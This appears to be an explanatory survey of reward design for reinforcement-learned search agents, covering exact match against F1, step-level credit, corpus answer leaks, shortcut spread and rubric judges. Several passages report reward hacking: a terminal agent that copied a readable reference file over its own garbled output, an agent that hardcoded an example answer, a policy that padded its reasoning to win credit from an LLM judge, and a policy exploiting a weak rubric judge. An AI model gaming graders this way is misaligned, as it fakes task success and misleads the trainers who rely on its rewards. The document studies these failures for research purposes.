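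A rollout's length can affect its reward even when the reward formula has no term for length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) stopped each rollout at 8,192 tokens. A rollout that reached the limit usually had no answer and so received no reward, which favoured shorter attempts. In their longest run with an F1 reward, the agent's tool calls per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and its tokens fell from 6,435 to 3,694.

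### Exact match against F1 in training

F1 had become close to standard by early 2026, when Xu, Lu and colleagues compared it with exact match in their paper *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, using Search-R1's training questions, retriever and 2018 Wikipedia corpus. They varied the prompt, then the reward, then the update rule.

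Search-R1's prompt tells the model to reason before every action. A shorter prompt that lets the model search or answer directly raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.422 for the larger model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the smaller. With the longer prompt, training eventually collapsed as the model filled its output with markers that open a passage of reasoning. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of these markers had a correlation of 0.43 with reward, compared with roughly zero in a stable run. Late in the collapse, the model wrote that it could not answer.

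The reward comparison used the shorter prompt and PPO:

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Agents trained with F1 as the reward did worse than agents trained with exact match, even when they were tested on F1. Their answers were slightly longer, averaging 2.85 words against 2.42 early in training. The larger problem was that they began to leave questions unanswered. When their overall score dropped sharply, so did the share of questions they answered, while their accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly steady.

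Xu and colleagues fixed this with two small penalties:

$$R_{F1+} = F_1 - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rollout that searches but gives no answer now scores −0.1, while one that searches and answers wrongly scores at least 0. Training became stable, and the agent overtook the one trained on exact match.

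The cause of the drift is still unclear. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a missing answer and a wrong one both earning zero, which gave the policy no reason to attempt an answer. But exact match also treats the two the same way, and it did not cause the collapse. If anything, F1 gives more reason to answer, since a wrong answer often shares a word with the reference. Xu and colleagues also didn't try the penalties with exact match, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of F1 from that of the penalties.

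*CodeScout* (2026), which trains agents to find the relevant files and functions in a body of code, had a similar failure. In early experiments, a 14-billion-parameter agent trained on F1 often used up its turns without submitting anything. *CodeScout* added a bonus for finishing on exactly the last permitted turn. This encourages the agent to submit, but also to use every turn even when it needs fewer.

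The study finally compared update rules, with exact match as the reward. REINFORCE, an older method that uses the reward directly without comparing it with a baseline, averaged 0.437 for the larger model. GRPO averaged 0.433 but often collapsed, and PPO averaged 0.422. REINFORCE also used fewer searches per question than PPO (1.35 against 1.97). Adding the penalised F1 reward to REINFORCE raised the average to 0.442. The reward contributed about 0.005 of the total improvement from 0.403 to 0.442 at the final step, and the prompt and update rule contributed the rest. Xu and colleagues' reproduction of Search-R1 scored below the published 0.431, so the final agent beat the published result by only about 0.01.

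Jayadas and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, with three runs per reward, each using a different random seed. After up to 180 steps, the average score across seven test sets was 0.271 for models trained with exact match, 0.305 with F1, and 0.307 with F1 plus a minimum reward of 0.1 for any properly formatted answer. Exact match came last with every seed. If the reward made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 27. But the runs were short, and one exact-match run later recovered strongly. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they used to report its score.

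The agents trained on exact match mostly failed by not finishing. They left 22.8 per cent of multi-hop rollouts unfinished, against 12.7 per cent for F1 and 5.0 per cent for F1 with the minimum. Among completed rollouts, accuracy peaked at two searches for all three rewards, and the exact-match agents were the most accurate at that peak. The two studies disagree about which reward is better, but in both, the weaker agent did worse largely because it failed to answer. Trainers should probably deal with missing answers before choosing between exact match and F1.

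### One reward for dozens of steps

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match did badly because it was too sparse, with most rollouts scoring zero. At the start of training, fewer than 5 per cent of rollouts matched the reference. They made five attempts per question. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.047, all five fail with probability 0.953⁵, or about 79 per cent, and under GRPO the question then contributes nothing. The real share of such questions was probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on the easy ones. With eight attempts, the same calculation gives about 68 per cent, so a larger group might help as much as a different reward. They did not record how rewards varied within each group, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

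Another remedy is to choose the questions more carefully. Wan and colleagues had their starting model attempt each question 256 times, then dropped the questions it almost never solved or solved too often.

F1 makes the reward less sparse, but GRPO can give partial credit as much weight as full credit. Suppose seven of eight rollouts earn 0 and the eighth answers "Pierre Curie", for 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

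Even when rewards differ, they don't show which steps caused the difference. This credit assignment problem gets worse as rollouts get longer, because one misread page at the end can penalize dozens of good searches. Long rollouts are also too expensive to run in the numbers needed to average out such errors.

A process reward is meant to score the steps themselves. *AutoSearch* (2026) takes an intermediate answer at each step and rewards any gain in F1 over the best earlier one. If those answers score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the second and fourth steps receive 0.5 each and the third receives nothing.

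Jin, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 when the agent answered wrongly but had retrieved a passage containing the reference answer. The bonus lowered the average score in three of four comparisons, in the worst case from 0.389 to 0.340. They conclude that the outcome reward is already enough to teach the policy to write good queries. The bonus is also crude, since a passage can contain the right words by coincidence.

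### When step-level credit over-corrects

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared one outcome reward with three ways of assigning credit to steps. They rebuilt all four methods on the same version of GRPO and trained them on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions, with up to four tool calls per rollout. The outcome method is Search-R1's exact-match reward. The others work as follows:

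- GiGPO finds similar situations in different rollouts and compares what the agent did next.
- IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer.
- Tree-GRPO starts several continuations from the same point in a rollout and compares how they turn out.

The test covered 4,125 questions from five datasets, with four attempts at each question. The table gives average exact match as a percentage. "Native" is the tool-call format a model learned before this training, and "tagged" is the simpler format from Search-R1.

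| Starting model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, tagged | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tagged | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tagged | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

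The outcome reward gave the best result in three of the five comparisons. The exceptions were the two in which a model had to give up a format it already knew, and the change of format alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by seven points. IGPO's results ranged from nearly the best to by far the worst. Zhao, Ding and colleagues suggest that the probability a weak model assigns to the right answer is too noisy to measure how useful a search was.

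They then examined the Qwen3-8B agents' searches on another 2,000 questions whose supporting documents they knew. At each step, they gave the untrained model the same search history, asked it for the next query, and compared that query's results with those of the trained agent's query. Recall is the percentage of supporting documents found, and overlap is the percentage of results that earlier searches had already returned.

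| Method | Searches per question | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2.00 | 37.23 | 41.73 | 4.20 | 7.87 |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.58 | 40.00 | 10.48 | 7.64 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.09 | 43.62 | 40.15 | 36.02 |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.76 | 42.55 | 26.51 | 8.66 |

GiGPO's agent wrote much better queries but stopped searching sooner. GiGPO gives a step more reward the closer it is to the end of the rollout, which favours short rollouts. IGPO's agent searched the most, and 40 per cent of its results were repeats. IGPO gives a reward at every step, and when the final answer is wrong those rewards dominate the update, so the agent learns to keep searching. Zhao, Ding and colleagues call this over-correction, meaning that the reward improves one part of the search but worsens another.

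The over-correction is clearer in the searches than in the answers. On these 2,000 questions, IGPO's agent scored 66.08, the outcome-trained agent 63.98 and GiGPO's agent 63.50. The untrained model also repeated 36 per cent of results when it continued IGPO's long search histories, so much of the repetition came from the number of searches already made. The outcome-trained agent's queries found fewer supporting documents than the untrained model's, though they repeated fewer results.

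The corpus mattered more than any of these methods. It lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. With the outcome reward, the policy still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, and 831 on every attempt. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, so GRPO reinforced correct answers that were probably guesses from memory. Adding the missing documents raised average scores by two to six points and moved the outcome method from third place to first.

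The main comparison allowed only four tool calls, so it provides little evidence about how well the methods assign credit over dozens of steps. When Zhao, Ding and colleagues raised the limit to 32, three of the methods scored about 5 per cent lower and Tree-GRPO scored roughly the same. Even then, the agents averaged only four to eight searches, because the questions rarely needed more.

### Partial credit for entities found along the way

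Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, trained agents with a limit of 40 tool calls, where near misses are a bigger waste. Their method, E-GRPO, bases partial credit on information that trainers normally discard. Many training questions start out simple, and a program makes them harder by replacing names with descriptions. "Who was the director of *Titanic*?" becomes a question about a 1997 film starring Leonardo DiCaprio, and then his name is replaced with a clue about his Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent has to identify both DiCaprio and *Titanic* to reach the answer, James Cameron.

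E-GRPO keeps the replaced names and looks for them in the agent's written reasoning. Let γᵢ be the share of names that rollout i mentions, and γ̂ᵢ that share divided by the highest share in its group. The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha \hat{\gamma}_i & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout breaks the format or runs too long} \end{cases}$$

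With α at 0.3, a group of three rollouts on the *Titanic* question would score as follows:

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage | E-GRPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names both, answers correctly | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.40 |
| Names Leonardo, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.71 | 0.15 | −0.53 |
| Names neither, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.87 |

The near miss still counts as a failure here, but a milder one. In a group with no right answers, it would get a positive advantage. α has no effect in that group, because it multiplies every reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. An answer with one correct name, in a group where the others have none, can therefore get as large an advantage as a correct answer to another question.

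Right rollouts tended to mention more of the names than wrong ones. Of the questions with both kinds, the right rollouts mentioned more names on average in 1,939, and the wrong ones did in 487. Zhao, Li and colleagues ignore names that appear only in search results, because agents often retrieved the key fact but didn't use it.

In a simulated environment built on Wikipedia, a seven-billion-parameter agent averaged 64.2 on seven question sets with E-GRPO and 61.4 with ordinary GRPO. Another agent of that size, trained on the live web, rose from 6.3 to 9.3 per cent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. A 30-billion-parameter agent gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points on four research benchmarks, which is small enough to need confirmation. Raising α, the weight on the entity reward, from 0.3 to 0.5 made the smaller agent worse on all four benchmarks, and on two of them worse than with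 no entity reward.

### Strict matching or a flexible judge

E-GRPO searches for names by exact string match, so "DiCaprio" would not count if the stored name were "Leonardo". Zhao, Li and colleagues first tried a language model that could recognise different wordings, but the policy learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that contained none of the right names, and the model still gave it partial credit. String matching took less compute and gave no credit for such padding. However, it doesn't penalise wrong names, so an agent could mention many in the hope of hitting the right ones.

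Wan and colleagues' judge had the easier task of comparing one short answer with one short reference. The E-GRPO judge read long passages written by the policy, which gave the policy far more room to influence the verdict. A flexible judge is therefore safest with short answers, although long answers need it most because string comparison doesn't work on them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested a compromise in which a language model wrote five to ten variants of each name before training, such as abbreviations and alternative spellings, and the grader looked for an exact match with any of them. The 30-billion-parameter agent improved by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three of the four benchmarks and scored the same on BrowseComp. Because the list was fixed, the policy could not gain reward by persuading a judge during training, but a correct name missing from the list still received no reward.

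## How does an agent learn to find answers without doing the research?

An outcome reward is the same whether the agent worked out the right answer or copied it from a leak, a place in the corpus where it can read the expected answer directly. Trainers can create leaks by accident, because a simulated web has to contain the evidence for its training questions, and a language model has often written those questions from the same documents. If an ordinary search happens to return a leak and the rollout earns a reward, training makes that search more likely.

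### How leaks get into a corpus

| Leak | How automatic question writing produces it | What the agent doesn't practise |
|---|---|---|
| A table or list with many answers | The writer asks the same thing about many items, and one page compares them all | Gathering evidence on each item |
| The source document, findable by its wording | The writer has the document at hand and repeats its phrases, names or numbers | Working out what to search for |
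| A copy of the question set | Trainers store questions alongside pages, or collect web pages that reprint a public dataset | Any research at all |
| One page that settles a multi-hop question | The writer piles up clues without checking whether one page covers them | Following one fact to the next |

Answer tables result from writing questions in bulk. In a framework like Chen and colleagues' DR-Anything, which generates each question from a seed, a trainer might use only company names as seeds. The questions would then probably be similar enough that one page comparing all the companies could answer them all. A reviewer who read the questions one at a time would not notice this problem.

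Wording leaks are harder to avoid, because the agent can't answer a question unless the source document is in the corpus. A question that repeats a document's phrases is already a good query for it. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) includes a long question about a trade union leader in western Canada. Its clues range from the origin of a city's name to a pickleball player with the same name as the leader. It also repeats the leader's remark that people want to work, not protest. In the second round, the agent put that phrase into a query, and the results named Jack Munro. The query also contained the union's initials and the name of the city, which the question only hints at, so the agent had done some of the research.

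A simulated web can include copies of the question set taken from the live web. If the training questions came from a public dataset, the live search results that DR-Anything stores could include a page that reprints the dataset with its answers. Newly written questions avoid this at first. But Ai2 has published its environments, as open research groups generally do, so a corpus collected from the web next year could contain this year's questions. Copies of a benchmark on the web also spoil tests run on the live web.

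A model that knows the answer can also reveal it in the example searches it writes for an agent to imitate. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains an agent to search a corpus directly with text-matching commands, avoids this by building each example backwards. It finds the last document first, then the name that leads to it, and so on back to the start. The agent sees the finished chain in the normal order, with only the evidence a searcher would have had at each step.

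An agent can answer some questions from a single page because a page about a person or company usually contains most of the facts that a question writer would use to describe them. In one question that Deng and colleagues examined, the answer is a Pacific holding company that grew out of businesses a hotelier started in Apia, Samoa, in the early 1900s. The question writer presumably intended the agent to identify the hotelier first. Instead, the agent's first query combined Apia, the period, hospitality and "holding company", and a single search result named Grey Investment Group and described its business.

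*LiteResearcher* (2026) gives an example of an agent that did the research. It had to identify someone from six scattered clues, and it confirmed each clue in a separate source because no single page contained the answer. The researchers also read their example rollouts by hand to make sure none contained a leaked answer.

### Why adding clues doesn't guarantee a longer search

Deng and colleagues measure a question's difficulty by the cheapest route to its answer, whatever route the writer had in mind. Let y* be the answer and P any subset of the question's clues. Ans(P) is the set of candidates that satisfy every clue in P, and P is identifying if y* is the only one left. Let Q(P) be the smallest number of searches that yields evidence for all the clues in P, where each query uses only names and values from the question or from earlier results. The cost of the cheapest route is

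$$Q^* = \min_{P\,:\,\text{Ans}(P) = \{y^*\}} Q(P)$$

Two quantities keep Q(P) from falling too low. M(P) is the number of searches needed to collect the evidence if the agent could write any query it liked. D(P) is the length of the shortest possible chain of queries in which each one needs a fact from the one before. Then

$$Q(P) \geq \max\{M(P),\, D(P)\}$$

To find a scientist's fellow students, for example, an agent may first have to find their supervisor's name. If the question includes that name, the agent needs fewer searches. If the agent can use the question alone to write a single query that returns evidence for any identifying subset of the clues, then Q* is 1, however many clues the writer added.

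One printed question describes a year with four clues. The first three are that a convention on displaced persons opened for signature, an American network broadcast its first regular colour programmes, and two famous martial artists fought in a country on the Paraná River. The fourth is a riddle about the United Nations agency behind the convention. The agent searched only for the television broadcast and immediately took 1951 as its main candidate. The convention would also have identified the year, since it is usually called the 1951 Refugee Convention.

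An agent that gets only one attempt may miss a shortcut that is hard to find. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes thousands of attempts and training reinforces the ones that succeed, so shortcuts matter more in training than in a single test.

Long rollouts don't rule out shortcuts. Deng and colleagues gave a strong model 200 questions from OpenSeeker, a public training set. Its successful attempts averaged 50.2 searches, but the answer first appeared, on average, in round 2.5. Some of the later searches were probably useful checks, because finding a name on a page doesn't prove that it is the answer. In 20 per cent of the successful attempts, the model named the answer before any retrieved page contained it. That suggests memory rather than a leak, although Deng and colleagues count it as a shortcut too. In one printed case, the model proposed Cleopatra before its first search.

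They also tested whether early answers make worse practice material. They trained the same model to imitate 3,000 rollouts from each of four collections, then tested it on BrowseComp:

| Source of the questions | Average searches | Round in which the answer first appears | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Six public datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7 |
| Six public datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7 |
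| Deng and colleagues' own | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9 |

With the number of searches held at 100, questions that kept the answer hidden for longer gave a score 3.2 points higher. The questions also differ in other ways, such as their subjects, so the delay may not explain the whole gain. Because this model learned by imitation, the experiment can't show what happens when a reward favours the early answer.

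### A table that answers every question

Suppose, as an invented example, that trainers write 500 questions from company filings, each asking for the year in which one company's long-term debt was highest. They expect the agent to find the filings for several years and compare the debt figures, which it manages a quarter of the time. The corpus also contains a page that lists the year of highest debt for each of the 500 companies. In one rollout in a hundred, the agent searches for something like "highest long-term debt by company and year", finds this page and copies the year from the company's row. This works 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise the agent misreads the row.

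The agent becomes slightly more likely to write that query in its next rollout, although it doesn't remember the page. The query names no company, so it works for all 500 questions, and every success reinforces the same few words. Credit for honest research is spread much more thinly, over queries that name particular companies and filings and over the reading of each figure. The shortcut is therefore easier to learn as well as better rewarded.

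Masking the retrieved text wouldn't prevent this, because the policy writes both the query and the answer. If training repeats the same questions many times, the policy may memorize some of the years, which would raise its closed-book accuracy on those questions.

### What a terminal agent did with an answer file

One documented case of this kind involves a terminal agent, which types commands on a computer instead of searching a corpus. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. It was supposed to extract one frame per second, crop each frame to the ticker, run text recognition and clean up the result. The grader compared the agent's text with a reference file and required a similarity of at least 0.85. By mistake, the reference file was in a folder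 the agent could read.

The agent found the reference file while looking around and read it. It still did the video work, but produced garbled text with repeated fragments. When it compared this text with the file, the similarity was only 0.368. It reasoned that its output should match the expected text and replaced its own version with the file's contents. This raised the similarity to 1, and the rollout earned the full reward.

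The agent first tried to solve the task itself and used the leak when that failed. A leak like this rewards failed attempts as successes in the rollouts where the agent most needs to learn that something went wrong. Because plain GRPO gives every token in a rollout equal credit, training would reinforce the faulty video work along with the copying.

Yao and colleagues found other leaks in the same collection of training tasks. In one task, the instructions illustrated the output format with an example that was also the correct answer. The agent couldn't get its own program to work reliably, so it copied the example and wrote, "I've just created a hardcoded output file". In another task, the agent was meant to recover a formula from a voice recording. It found the grader's reference program, copied three numbers from it and noted that it hadn't needed the recording.

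These tasks came from an automatic pipeline, and a language model that reviewed them judged only 35.8 per cent to be sound. The most frequent fault was a grader that would accept an unsolved task. A second model reviewed a sample of 120 tasks. It agreed with the first on 94 of the 105 judged defective but on only 6 of the 15 judged sound, so the true share of sound tasks may be even lower. An agent trained on a random sample of the collection did worse on average than one trained with Yao and colleagues' full method. That method removed many kinds of defect and also penalised repetitive commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaks.

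In one respect, a leaked answer is harder for a search agent to find than for a terminal agent, which can list every file in a folder. The search agent sees only what the retriever returns, so it has to hit on a query that brings up the leaked page. It may eventually do so with enough rollouts.

### Why a rare shortcut spreads

The growth of a shortcut resembles natural selection. In the replicator equation, each strategy's share grows in proportion to its current share and to the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) traces the equation to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that the shares can describe a biological population, a set of beliefs or a mix of strategies in play. In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*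 (2026), the equation for how policies spread among learning agents contains a term that corresponds directly to selection in the replicator equation.

Let s be the share of rollouts that use the shortcut, q its success rate and p the success rate of honest search. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is sq + (1 − s)p. The shortcut's payoff exceeds this average by (1 − s)(q − p), so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s(1-s)(q-p)$$

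where k sets the speed of learning. The solution is

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + k(q-p)\,t$$

where s₀ is the share at the start. In the debt example, s₀ is 0.01, q is 0.95 and p is 0.25. With k set to 1, the shortcut reaches half of all rollouts after ln(99)/0.7, or about 6.6 time units:

| Time | Rollouts using the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.28 |
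| 4 | 14% | 0.35 |
| 6.6 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 8 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.89 |

A trainer who watched only the average reward would see it more than triple, as it might in a very successful run, even though honest search still succeeds a quarter of the time. A shortcut that is rare at first is not much safer. If it began in one rollout in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would reach half of all rollouts after 9.9 time units instead of 6.6.

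The calculation treats p and q as fixed, but real training should also improve honest search. If honest search succeeded 60 per cent of the time from the outset, the shortcut would need 13.1 time units to reach one half. If the two success rates were equal, the shortcut would not grow at all. How far the shortcut spreads therefore depends on how quickly honest search improves. The shortcut has the biggest advantage on hard questions, where p is lowest, and those are usually the questions trainers most want the agent to practise on.

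The equation also assumes that growth is proportional to the shortcut's current share, which makes it fast from the start. Suppose instead that the policy has a single adjustable score, that a logistic curve converts this score into the share s, and that training moves the score along the gradient of the average reward. The rate of growth then becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s^2(1-s)^2(q-p)$$

With the same numbers, the shortcut takes about 155 time units to reach 50 per cent, and it spends nearly 90 per cent of that time below 10 per cent. Neither version can predict how many training steps a language model would take, because many of the model's behaviours share its billions of adjustable numbers. The better-rewarded behaviour takes over in both versions, but trainers have much longer to notice it in the second.

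Some details of real training speed up the shortcut's spread and others slow it. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is never more than 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, so the advantages at least double. A penalty for drifting from the original model holds the shortcut back. Chance matters too, since when 1 per cent of rollouts use the shortcut, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain it. The calculation also puts every rollout into one of two classes, but the terminal agent's rollout doesn't fit this division because the agent made an honest attempt and then copied.

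### If only some of the questions leak

Now suppose the table covers only a share ℓ of the questions. The outcome then depends on what the agent does on the rest.

If the agent looks for the table first and goes back to the filings when it finds none, it loses nothing on the questions without a leak. The average advantage of this habit is ℓ(q − p), which is always positive. With leaks in 10 per cent of the questions, the habit takes ten times as long to reach one half, about 66 time units, but it still spreads through the whole training set. If the wasted search slightly lowers success on the other questions, for example from 0.25 to 0.23, the habit grows only if more than about 3 per cent of the questions leak.

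An agent that gives up when it can't find the table succeeds on a share ℓq of all questions. This strategy beats honest search only if ℓ is greater than p/q, or about 26 per cent. With fewer leaks than that, training should suppress it.

The agent might also learn to recognise which questions leak, perhaps from a phrase that the question writer always used for companies in the table. It could then use the shortcut only on those questions and research the rest properly. It would come to use the shortcut more often on the leaky questions even if there were few of them, and tests on other questions would not reveal the problem. This would require reinforcement learning to tie an action to a superficial feature of the question.

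### Planted cues in *Spurious Tool Use*

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether it does by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions, half factual questions from Natural Questions and half maths problems from DeepMath. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and was rewarded only for correct answers. In each run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one type. Three of the cues went with the factual questions: a tag that looked like an entry number in a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between markers. None of these affects whether a question needs a search.

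After training, the researchers gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. They used problems from DeepMath and also from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that had played no part in the training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent searched the web:

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
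| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Answer-marker instruction | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. When the agent had trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time changed its search rate by less than 2 points, so the cues themselves didn't prompt it to search.

During training, the cue always matched the type of question, so an agent that searched because it saw the tag would have behaved the same and earned the same reward as one that searched because the question was factual. Unneeded searches also do little harm to accuracy. With the web index tag, the agent searched in 40 per cent of cases on GSM8K, yet its accuracy was 83.0 per cent, against 84.4 without the tag. A grader that checks only answers would barely penalise these searches.

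The reverse experiment failed. The researchers added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to maths problems and then to factual questions, but Python use rose by at most 1.4 points more than in the run without cues. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent had no growing habit of using Python for the cues to become associated with, because its accuracy on maths stayed between 45 and 50 per cent during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent. In support of this, the search cues also had little effect on maths problems. The meaning of the cue seems to matter as well, since programming cues on factual questions changed the amount of searching by at most 3.5 points. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one pair of tasks and one model.

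Yang and colleagues then made the answer-marker cue less reliable by adding it to some maths problems too:

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Increase in searches on DeepMath, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The effect disappears between 80 and 70 per cent. At 50 per cent the cue carries no information, so the 2.1 points there are probably noise. Each condition had only one training run of 30 steps, and the threshold might well be different in a second run. It might also be different in a longer run, since even a weak association would have more time to grow.

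The experiment involved unnecessary searches and no leaked answers, but it shows that an agent can learn to act on a cue in the question when that cue reliably accompanies success. Questions written from templates contain many such cues. A phrase that appears only in questions about companies in the table would be as reliable as the strongest cue in the experiment.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The effect of the cue on searching fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on maths held up. But they report results for this reward only on maths problems, where search is never needed, so an agent that had become reluctant to search at all would have done equally well.

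### When is reading the table good research?

If a financial regulator had published the debt table, an analyst who ignored it and went through 500 companies' filings would be wasting time. An analyst who used the table would run one query and read one row, as the agent does in the example. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether looking up the answer was a shortcut.

Where the table came from matters more. A regulator's table is evidence because it is compiled from the filings, and would be different if a company's debt had peaked in a different year. If the trainers' own answer list were in the corpus, it would show only which answer earns the reward, even if that answer is wrong. On the *Lion King* question, an agent that copied the answer list would earn the reward with "Kwaheri", while one that found a real list of characters and answered "Rafiki" would earn nothing.

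The evidence is usually genuine in the other two leaks, where the agent finds the source document by its wording or finds a single page that settles a multi-hop question. Grey Investment Group really does match the description, and a user who had asked that question would be glad of a quick answer. The problem is that the question is a poor exercise. Deng and colleagues measure the route that takes the least work for an ideal solver, which answers only after finding evidence that singles out one candidate. If that route takes little work, the question is easy, and an agent that follows it may be completely honest. They call it a shortcut because the agent skips the practice that the question was written to provide.

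This practice matters because real users write differently from question generators. Someone asking about a half-remembered union leader doesn't have the source document open and won't supply its exact phrases. With such a user, an agent would lose much of the advantage it gained from learning to paste a question's most distinctive words into a query. It would keep most of the advantage of looking for a compiled table before collecting figures one by one, because the web has many such tables.

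Trainers can also make the agent work with a table instead of copying an answer from it. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) has an agent browse from a set of starting pages and write questions whose answers require combining information, for example by doing calculations, sorting candidates or analysing a table. In the debt example, a trainer could ask in how many of the last ten years one company's debt exceeded another's. A table of yearly figures would be the right source, but no cell would contain the answer.

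Even with a genuine table, an agent can stop too early. The compiler may have left out leases or used an old edition of the accounts, and the agent could find this out with one more search by opening the filing for the peak year. But the table is usually correct, and in those cases an outcome reward gives the agent nothing extra for checking.

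## How do agents game the grader?

Even in a corpus with no leaks, an agent can earn an undeserved reward if the grader makes mistakes. The risk is greatest for long answers, because trainers have to rely on a language model to judge them. But judges of short answers also have weaknesses that agents can learn to exploit during training.

### How a judge scores a long answer

A rubric breaks one large judgment into several small ones. In DR Tulu, Ai2's agent from November 2025, each question has its own criteria, and a separate language model gives the final answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of them. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, define the score of an answer y to a question x as

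$$S(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \cdot J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k\,:\,w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where r_k is a criterion, w_k its weight and J the judge's mark. A negative weight penalises something the answer should not do.

Suppose a question asks why a company's debt rose, and the judge marks an answer like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes the rise to an acquisition | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the debt before and after | 2 | 0.5 |
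| Explains how the company financed the deal | 1 | 0 |
| Includes figures about unrelated companies | −2 | 0 |

The score is 4/6, or 0.67. If the agent adds a vague sentence about "financing arrangements" and the judge accepts it, the score rises to 0.83 without any further research. If the agent also pads the answer with figures about other companies, the score falls to 0.5, but only because the rubric includes the last criterion. The judge reads only the final answer, so this is still an outcome reward.

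### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how far training exploits a judge's mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' decisions but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

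| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: decisions that wrongly gave credit, before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medical: new credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: decisions that wrongly gave credit, before training | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: new credits that the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that wrongly gave credit in only a tenth of its decisions was therefore wrong about most of the new credits by the end of training. Part of the rise may have come from real improvements running out, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credits. But the answers did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving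 to the end.

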